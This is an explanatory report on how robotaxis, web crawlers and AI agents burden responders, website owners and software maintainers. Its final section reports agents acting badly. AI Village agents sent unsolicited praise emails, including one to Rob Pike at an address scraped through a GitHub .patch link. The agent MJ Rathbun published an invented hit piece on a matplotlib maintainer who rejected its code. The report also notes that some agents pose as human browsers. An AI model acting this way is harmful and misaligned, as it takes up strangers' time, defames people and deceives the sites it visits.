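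In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, supporters described a car that got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it. This is good evidence that responders need help, but the larger penalty would probably not have applied, because the officer took only about 30 minutes and the clock would have started later. The press release also incorrectly describes the roughly 1,500 stops during the power cut as stalled cars.

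SEIU California, a labour union, sponsored the bill, and organizations representing firefighters, police chiefs and highway patrol officers supported it. SEIU also wanted the new jobs created by driverless cars to stay in the United States, which explains some provisions better than safety does. For example, remote drivers must work in the country, although legislators also cited the risk of delays in long-distance connections.

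The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organization, objected in April that the bill was too prescriptive. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), it argued that regulators should specify the performance they want and let companies decide how to achieve it. It also complained that the bill would disrupt rules that the DMV had spent two years preparing and that no one had yet seen work. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association also asked for patience and pointed to its members' training of first responders.

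The Assembly Committee on Transportation shared some of these doubts. It called a fixed arrival time for technicians unreasonable because companies can't predict traffic, and noted that drivers in Los Angeles lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. It also warned that federal law might take precedence over a state's design requirements for a manual override. Congress generally leaves vehicle safety standards to NHTSA, and Covington thinks even California's existing requirement for a voice device could face a challenge on this ground.

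The committee cited research on staffing ratios by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise between five and seven driverless vehicles. People supervising only three tended to interfere too much and mistake normal driving for a problem. This counts against the bill's original requirement of one remote worker for every three cars. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. But these workers answer requests from cars instead of watching them continuously, so the research doesn't show what Waymo's ratio should be.

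Legislators removed or softened most of the provisions that critics attacked. The Reason Foundation, the Assembly Committee on Transportation and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* together describe the earlier versions.

| Subject | Versions earlier in 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One for every three cars, later one for every five | No ratio |
| Technicians | Arrival within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
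| Manual control | An emergency steering wheel for responders in every commercial car | Remote control is enough for cars without manual controls |
| Blocked lanes | Removal within 5 minutes, or 30 if staff had to come | Penalty after 30 minutes of blocking an emergency, counted from the request for a technician |

A second committee also influenced the bill. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that responders could receive too many alerts if companies had to report every fault affecting a few cars. Under the enacted text, companies must send an alert only when a failure affects a substantial number. The committee also called the requirement that outside contractors employ at least 50 technicians "seemingly arbitrary", since a small towing company might be closer. Legislators kept the number but allowed contractors to use towing companies that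 already work with the police or other public agencies.

The Reason Foundation was right about the early bill, but its criticism applies much less to the law that passed. Its preference for performance standards also supports a stricter geofence, one that requires the street to be clear rather than requiring the company to send an order within two minutes. People who object to staffing requirements have good reason to support measuring whether the fire engine got through.

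### Texas and Germany

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger fleet oversight. They build on a 2025 state law that requires companies to get state authorisation and file a plan explaining how first responders should deal with their cars, including how to reach the company and remove a car from the road.

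The Texas law relies on that plan instead of setting deadlines as California does. It has no 30-second limit for answering a call and no emergency geofence. Texas has also barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin depends on the state to act when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. California's cities don't license robotaxis either, but from 2028 they will be able to sue. Texas gives companies more freedom to find good methods, but a plan is harder to enforce than a time limit, because a dispatcher can easily tell when a company has missed the limit.

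Germany legalised driverless vehicles in defined areas in 2021. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor can work remotely, but if the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can find.

The German arrangement makes clear who has the power to act, and a vehicle that has lost the link to its supervisor won't keep driving into a fire scene. But the stopped vehicle can still block the road, and the supervisor can't approve a way out without the link. A firefighter in Hamburg would then face much the same problem as one dealing with a Zoox in San Francisco during a network failure.

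### The red button and the firefighter's key

Other industries solved parts of this problem long ago. International standards for industrial machines specify an emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background, which anyone within reach can press. Pressing it overrides whatever the machine is doing. The button stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

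Workers can use the emergency stop button on an unfamiliar machine without training. Safety standards treat the button as an addition to guards and other protection, not a replacement for them. Likewise, a company shouldn't be able to excuse a driverless car that fails to stop for an officer's raised palm by saying the officer could have called the hotline.

A stopped machine in a factory is usually safe, but a stopped robotaxi may block an ambulance, so responders need a way to move the car as well as stop it. A factory also controls who can reach its stop buttons, whereas anyone on the pavement could press one on a robotaxi, perhaps on a busy road, so the control needs some protection against pranksters.

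Firefighters' control of lifts comes closer to what they need on the street. The American lift safety code divides it into two phases. In the first, a smoke detector or a key switch in the lobby recalls the lifts to a chosen floor, or to another one if the smoke is on that floor. The lifts open their doors there and stop answering ordinary calls. In the second phase, a firefighter inside the lift turns a key and operates it directly. The doors open only while the firefighter holds a button, and a firefighter who sees smoke can close them again by letting go before they are fully open.

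The lift recall resembles an emergency geofence, and the key inside the lift resembles a manual override. But the lift's controls are in the building, so a firefighter doesn't have to persuade the manufacturer's call centre to send an order. An inspector can also test whether the lift arrives at the right floor. If the code had followed California's geofence rule, the lift company would have had two minutes to order its lifts down, and sending the order would have been enough.

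Lifts are much easier to control than cars because they run in fixed shafts and can't get stuck behind a fire engine. That is a reason to allow exceptions for cars that can't leave, but it doesn't explain why a crew should have to assume the street is clear because an order was sent.

### What responders still have to learn

Firefighters' lift controls also show the value of uniformity. The keys used to vary, so a crew might need several or have to find the right one at the building. In 2007, the American code specified a standard key. Older lifts can still have other locks, but a firefighter who learns the procedure can use it in a building she has never entered, even in another county, whoever made the lift.

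California's rules achieve some of this. Every company must answer within the same time limit, accept an ordinary street address in a geofence and give its staff the same powers over a car. Each must also publish a plan that covers the same subjects, such as how to identify its cars, approach them safely and contact its staff.

But those plans can give different answers. A firefighter still has to know which company owns the car, what number to call, where to find its voice device and whether it has a steering wheel. She also has to know how to tell that the car won't start moving, and whether she can put it in neutral herself. An agency that wants to send geofences must get instructions from every company, and each company has 30 business days to provide them. Three companies had permits for commercial driverless service in June 2026, and more may follow.

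Better training would help, and the police commission's guidelines should make companies' courses more consistent. But standardizing the controls would help more. As long as companies' controls differ, crews have to remember several procedures, some of which they may not use for years, and people forget rarely used procedures, particularly under stress.

A state can standardise some of these without regulating car design. California could set up a single phone number that connects responders to the company that owns the car in front of them, and a single channel that sends each geofence to every fleet at once. Federal law would be less of an obstacle to these measures than to a rule about switches or steering wheels. A common release switch, in the same place on every car, would probably need a standard from NHTSA, and would be a good candidate for the minimum standards that Representative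 Mullin's bill would require.

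## Websites and the agents that visit them

Someone who runs a website often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or a machine, let alone which company sent it. A firefighter whose street is blocked by a robotaxi can at least see the car and the company's name on its door.

A crawler is a program that collects pages in bulk, usually so that a company can build a search index or train an AI model. A web agent visits sites to do a task for one user, such as finding and buying a kettle under $40. The crawler may request millions of pages that nobody has asked to read, while the agent opens roughly the pages its user might have opened. The website's operator may not have chosen to deal with either one.

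### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Since 1994, website operators have used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may read. The file sits at a fixed place on each site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before anything else. A small shop might publish this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /basket/
```

The shop uses the first two lines to ask GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, to stay out of the whole site. It uses the other two to ask all other crawlers to keep away from addresses beginning with "/basket/". Crawlers may read anything the file doesn't forbid, and if a site has no such file, they may read everything.

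A website's robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers avoid certain pages, and the server will still send those pages to any visitor that asks for them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification of robots.txt in 2022. It states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler follows the rules only if its operator has programmed it to.

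This arrangement also requires the website's owner to act first. The shopkeeper has to know that robots.txt exists, learn GPTBot's name, and add an entry whenever another company launches a crawler she doesn't want. Until she does, the lack of an entry counts as permission. She could shut out all crawlers, but she would then disappear from search results unless she listed the search engines she wanted to keep. Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for a tool like this, but many had never heard of robots.txt or could not control the file on their own sites.

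Larger sites have been quicker to restrict AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, cites a study of the websites behind widely used collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites. The growth later slowed, according to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), and a small but growing number of sites now explicitly invite AI crawlers.

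Search engines used to send site owners readers in return for crawling their sites, but they may now be sending fewer. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI-generated summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't, and they clicked a source cited in the summary in 1%. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may need fewer clicks for the kinds of questions that trigger a summary. But a site that gets fewer readers from search has less reason to pay for serving crawlers.

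### What crawlers cost

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, where they are cheap to serve, but crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. The figures cover all bots, not just those that work for AI companies.

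Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in May 2024, which cost the project more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly, so most of the downloads were of no use to its operator either. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its download traffic fell by 75%, which saved about $1,500 a month.

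For a small project, the staff time that crawlers take up can be a bigger problem than the bandwidth. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week dealing with aggressive crawlers, and that the service was having dozens of short outages a week. Maintainers like him also have to deal with unwanted AI-written code contributions.

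The desktop software project GNOME put a checkpoint called Anubis in front of its code. Anubis makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it shows the page. This is trivial for one reader but adds up for a crawler that requests many pages. One of GNOME's administrators reported that about 81,000 requests arrived in two and a half hours and only 3% passed. Some of the failures may have been people whose browsers couldn't run the puzzle. Everyone who passes has to wait a moment, so keeping crawlers out also inconveniences human readers.

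These reports come from sites that crawlers harmed badly, so they don't show what crawlers cost an average website. They also concern bulk collection. A shopping agent that opens ten pages for its user costs about as much to serve as a person who opens ten pages, so a site owner who objects to the agent needs an argument other than cost.

### Whether automated visitors obey

In 2025, researchers at Duke University tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the files on the university's own websites and watching 130 bots that identified themselves. Over 40 days, the bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The researchers could match only named bots to their operators, and companies that hide their bots' names are probably no more careful about the rules.

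TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits if publishers worry about this, and its customers' sites aren't a random sample of the web.

Some of the disobedience comes from a disagreement about what robots.txt covers. In December 2025, OpenAI's documentation said that its rules "may not apply" when a ChatGPT user asks for a page. Google and Perplexity, an AI search company, took a similar position on visits that a user requests. Anthropic let sites use the file to refuse such visits by Claude. The IETF wrote its specification for crawlers, and a program that opens one page because somebody asked for it is hardly crawling. But a site owner can't tell from a single request whether it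 serves one reader or is part of a bulk collection.

Agents often don't help a site's owner identify them. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Developers had published both a stable name and network addresses for only seven, and a site needs both to verify a visitor's identity. At least six agents were set up to look like an ordinary person browsing. Missing documentation doesn't prove that an agent conceals what it is, but a site's owner has no better source.

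### Stating what a page may be used for

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, set up in 2025, is trying to let site owners express more about how machines may use their pages. Its drafts define a shared vocabulary for these preferences, including whether a company may train AI models on a page, and a way to attach them to robots.txt or to the page itself. The shopkeeper could then refuse AI training by every company at once, without learning any crawler's name. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, already has its own version. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes it as a line added to robots.txt that sets separate preferences for search, training, and use of the page as input to an AI system.

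Separating the uses matters most when one crawler serves several of them. *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare describes a small site's choice as allowing AI training or losing discoverability. A shared vocabulary would let the site refuse training and stay discoverable, if the crawler's operator complied. But the working group is not specifying any means of enforcement, and *terms.txt* criticizes robots.txt and its successors as declarations without enforcement. The vocabulary also concerns what happens to a page after a machine has read it, so a site can't use it to tell a shopping agent whether it may place an order.

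### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important lawsuit so far is about shopping agents. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

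Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later. The companies mainly disagreed about the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity had chosen not to use a label showing that the assistant was active, and Amazon would have used such a label to block the assistant. Perplexity called the legal threat "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

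Perplexity argues that a customer with an Amazon account has the right to use it through any browser she likes. It compares its assistant to Apple's Safari, which fills in her address and card number at the checkout. Nobody expects a password manager or a screen reader to identify itself to the shop. If Amazon could choose its customers' software, it could also require a browser that shows every advertisement. People who find crowded web pages hard to use, and for whom an agent is more than a convenience, would have the most to lose.

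Amazon compares itself to a shop that is open to the public, whose owner can still ask a visitor whom he works for and ask him to leave. In its view, an agent needs Amazon's permission even if a customer has lent it her password. Amazon has to handle the return when an agent orders the wrong size, and customers may blame Amazon if an agent is careless with their passwords. Unless agents identify themselves, Amazon can't set limits for them or trace a fault to the company that caused it.

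Both sides can be partly right, because a website's power to know who is visiting is separate from its power to refuse service. One can think that Comet should have identified itself as an AI agent and still doubt that Amazon should be free to block it.

### What the courts have ruled

In March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon during the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that a user's permission may not be enough once a website has prohibited agents. Kieran McCarthy, who had called her decision "a shockingly poor effort", later noted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals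 court seemed to agree with him.

That court, the Ninth Circuit, paused the order within days, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and cancelled it on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. Judge Milan Smith, explaining the decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), took his description of the technology from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others, including the browser maker Mozilla, had filed in support of Perplexity. Only the customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as her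 tool.

They also had reason to be cautious because the anti-hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts read ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, customers themselves might have been committing a crime by helping Perplexity get in.

Judge Smith wrote that the court did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would count as entering the site. Many agents run on their maker's computers instead of the customer's, so their requests come from the company. The law might treat these agents differently from those on customers' computers, even though the shop would receive much the same visit from either. This makes the legal distinction a weak basis for deciding how an agent should treat a website.

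There was also little evidence of harm. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges thought customers might well blame the assistant they had chosen to use. Amazon's expert gave only one security example that involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The clearest harm in the record was the time Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. Perplexity could have made the detection work unnecessary by labelling its assistant honestly, but Amazon would then have blocked it.

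Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. As of December 2026, the August ruling cancelling the injunction still stands, so the injunction does not keep Comet off Amazon while the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

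The August ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service with customers. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told people who had sent Muse to shop, in a popup, that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". If Amazon enforces those conditions against customers, a shopper could lose her account because of an agent's behaviour, even though Meta or Perplexity decided how the agent would present itself.

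### How a signed request works

A user-agent string proves little because the visitor supplies it. Another IETF working group, Web Bot Auth, is standardising a way for an agent to prove which company runs it. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the original drafts, which build on a 2024 standard for signing web requests.

The agent's maker creates two matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory on its website. When the agent requests a page from a shop, its software assembles a short text containing the shop's domain name, the location of the directory, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key. It signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.

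The shop's server looks up the public key in the directory and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the text or signed it with a different key. Because the text includes the shop's name, nobody can copy the signature and use it at another shop, and the expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse it at the same one. Once the shop has identified the agent, it can let the agent in, limit how fast it works, charge it or refuse it.

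A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key sent the request. It doesn't reveal who the user is, which is good for privacy, but it also can't show that the agent has a real customer or will behave well, since a malicious web page might have just given the agent hostile instructions. A site also can't refuse every unsigned request, because one could come from a person.

Signing requests is easiest for agents that run on their maker's servers. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' index that did so. Perplexity's Comet runs on customers' computers, and a private key copied onto millions of them would soon leak. Perplexity could sign each request on its servers instead, but it would then have to see every address the assistant visits.

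### Who has to do the work

Each of these methods gives the website, the company behind the visitor, and intermediaries such as Cloudflare different work to do.

| Method | Website operator | Agent or crawler company | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Learns the crawlers' names and keeps the file current | Reads the file and obeys it | Can maintain the file for its customers |
| AI preferences | States once which uses it allows | Keeps track of the permitted uses of each page | Can add a default statement |
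| Signed requests | Checks signatures and decides whom to admit | Creates keys, publishes them and signs | Can check signatures for its customers |
| Blocking | Detects unwanted visitors and filters them | Nothing | Can do the filtering, and so decides which visitors look suspicious |

The companies that build agents should do most of the adapting. There are far fewer of them than websites, each knows what it has built, and a company that starts signing its agents' requests does so for every site at once. An online shop owner who has to recognise each new agent is in the same position as a firefighter who has to learn each robotaxi company's protocol, except that new agents appear more often.

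She is also unlikely to check cryptographic signatures, so signing will help her only if the service that hosts or protects her site checks them. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers unless they choose otherwise. That spares small sites nearly all the work, but it gives one company a lot of influence over which machines can read the web. A default is also weaker evidence of what a site's owner wants. When Cloudflare announced that it would add preference lines to the files it manages for customers, it gave AI companies a reason to doubt that any particular line reflects the owner's wishes.

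Another way to divide the burden is for AI companies to pay websites for their content. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity among the customers of its commercial service, which delivers Wikipedia's content in bulk so that they don't have to crawl for it. Few small sites could run such a service, so *terms.txt* proposes a common protocol for consent and compensation. A volunteer project would gain from it only if the operators of crawlers that now ignore robots.txt agreed to use it.

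### When sites use identification against rivals

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. It has blocked Muse and also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

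Some of Amazon's objections to Muse would justify blocking it if they are true. Amazon says that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. But Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, Constantin reported. Blocking agents for that reason would protect Amazon's way of selling more than customers' accounts, and some customers probably use an agent to avoid the personalisation.

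Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a fair rule, and Amazon expected Meta to respect its refusal, but Amazon has not always followed the rule itself. In January 2026, small retailers complained that, without asking them, Amazon was listing their products and offering to have its own agent buy them from the retailers' websites. Amazon replied that they could opt out by email, which left them to discover the listings themselves.

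When an agent signs its requests, a site can identify it and block it with a single rule, while an agent that passes for a person keeps its access. If large sites use signatures mainly to block rivals, agent makers will have good reason not to sign, and small sites, which need signatures more than Amazon does, will lose a way to identify agents.

To prevent this, regulators could require every agent to identify itself, but let a dominant marketplace refuse an agent only for what it does, such as overloading the servers or mishandling passwords. The same rules would bind the marketplace's own agent. A small shop could still refuse any agent it wanted, since its refusal can't decide which agents survive. Amazon would have to admit a rival's agent that signed every request, stored no passwords and stayed within the limit on request rates, which would make Amazon's stated reasons easy to test.

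## People who receive calls, messages and offers from AI agents

A website can try to block an AI agent before it does anything, but a person usually learns of one only when its message arrives, and by then has already started spending time on it. There are detailed first-hand records of what followed in two incidents from the winter of 2025–26.

### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

In AI Village, an experiment run by the American nonprofit Sage, language-model agents pursue a goal in public view, each with its own computer and Google account. On 22 December 2025, the staff asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers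 and educators.

An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, worked out how this happened from logs on the website of the project that ran the agent. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site that hosts code for many software projects. This reveals an author's email address even if their profile hides it. About six minutes later, the agent had written and sent the email.

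Pike only had to read the email, but he wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. The email stated that it came from an AI system and that the project publishes all conversations with the system by default, so even a private request to be left alone could have ended up online.

Other recipients did refuse. Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, replied that spamming people was not a kindness and asked for confirmation that the agent had told the others. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." It isn't clear that these replies stopped anything. In AI Digest's narrative, which a language model wrote, van Rossum complains several minutes before the agent's log shows the email to him being sent. The narrative also quotes an agent welcoming the complaints as support for a "new policy" from Adam Binksmith, the project's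 co-creator, so Binksmith had apparently intervened before that agent discussed them.

Binksmith's team changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email and sent the agents the same instruction directly. On 26 December, Binksmith also barred them from commenting or proposing code on GitHub. He told Willison that the team should probably have acted sooner. The previous month, the project had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, which limited how many people the emails reached.

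Binksmith thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little of people's time, which is probably true of any single email. Willison objected that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time, and that nobody at the project had reviewed the messages. He added that closing the agents' email accounts would not have been enough, since an agent with free use of a computer can open new ones.

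### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He reviews pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to the project's code. In February 2026, he closed one from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

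The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted that the agent linked to the attack from the closed request. It later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

Closing the request had been routine, but afterwards Shambaugh answered the agent, wrote a series of posts explaining what had happened, spoke to several reporters and publicly asked the agent's owner to come forward. The technology news site Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw the article. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not the original discussion. This is only one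 person's impression, but it suggests that ignoring the attack would have harmed him.

The owner eventually came forward anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines, and the owner described it as a social experiment. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. After the complaints, the owner told the agent only to "act more professional".

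Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its owner directed it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. In each case, he had no way to reach whoever was responsible. The agent ran for another six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

Shambaugh's refusal kept the code out of matplotlib, but he still had to deal with the agent because his refusal never reached anyone willing to turn the agent off. Its operator responded only after his story became famous. The email to Pike included AI Village's name and web address, so critics knew whom to blame, and its staff responded within about a day.

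### What unwanted code costs maintainers

The more mundane problem for most maintainers is the number of requests they have to turn down. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for requests that maintainers had labelled AI "slop", meaning low-quality machine-made work. It found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, and maintainers accepted fewer than 1% of the total.

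A plain refusal usually worked, in that only 4.1% of authors protested. But each refusal dealt with only one author, and the requests came from 1,074 accounts. Hugging Face's Transformers library alone received 454 of them from 298 accounts. If a maintainer needed five minutes to open, judge and close each one, those 454 would have taken about 38 hours.

The five-minute figure is an assumption, because Raskin and colleagues did not measure working time. Half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours, but that includes the time before anyone looked at them. The count also misses projects that use other labels or none, and it relies on maintainers correctly identifying what a machine wrote.

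Better contributions also take up reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests written by agents and found that agents often abandoned a request when a reviewer asked for changes that required judgement. This wastes the reviewer's work, which the paper calls an "attention tax".

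Maintainers can also use AI to review code, but it may not save them work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer then reviewed about 10% more requests, and about 14% more comments on each, than maintainers who had not yet adopted it. Some of that extra work may have improved the software.

### The rules that projects have written

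Few projects have banned AI altogether. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies from popular projects and well-known organisations. Of these, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the code, and nearly half required contributors to disclose AI use.

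Software projects that allow AI tools often still refuse agents that act on their own. For example, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* lets people use AI to understand existing code or get ideas, but forbids bots and agents from opening pull requests or commenting. The project also closes AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks and asks every contributor whether they used AI.

These rules work only if contributors read and follow them. Among requests that maintainers had already marked as slop, Raskin's study found that only 13.9% of contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start. This is weak evidence about careful contributors, but the disclosure rule exists because of careless ones.

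Some maintainers now address the agents directly. In their policy, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and to update its memory to exclude the project from its list of targets. An agent trained to distrust commands in outside text might ignore this, although it could safely follow a request to stay away. Maintainers also have to think to write such instructions down. Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and smaller projects probably have fewer.

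### What the law makes an agent disclose

Legislators have mostly tried to protect recipients by making sure they know when they are dealing with a machine. A law California passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Bot users can avoid liability by clearly stating that the account is a bot.

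That law would not have helped Pike or Shambaugh, because the email to Pike said that it came from an AI and sold nothing, and MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent. The law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover private email.

The American rule on phone calls is stricter. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to AI-generated voices. A caller generally needs a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone. Similar limits apply to home lines, with more exceptions. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the rule knowingly.

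The ruling gives much less protection to a restaurant employee who answers an ordinary business landline, because the consent requirement mainly covers mobile and residential numbers. The ruling also did not require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial. An agent could therefore call to book a table without prior consent, and the employee might never learn that the caller was an AI.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act fills the second of these gaps. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them to tell people they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Legislators postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that summer but kept the date for Article 50, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026)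 and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-made content, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

| | California's bot law | US rule on AI voices | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Bots that deceive people online about a sale or a vote | Calls, mainly to mobile and home numbers | AI systems meant to interact directly with people |
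| Requires | No deception; disclosure avoids liability | Consent before most calls | Notice that it is an AI, unless obvious |
| Lets the recipient prevent contact | No | Often, by withholding consent | No |

Disclosure helps people decide how to respond. A restaurant employee who knows that the caller is a machine can speak in short, plain sentences without worrying about seeming rude. A software maintainer can decide not to spend an evening teaching a contributor who won't learn from it. Anyone who receives praise or a sales pitch can discount the apparent effort behind it.

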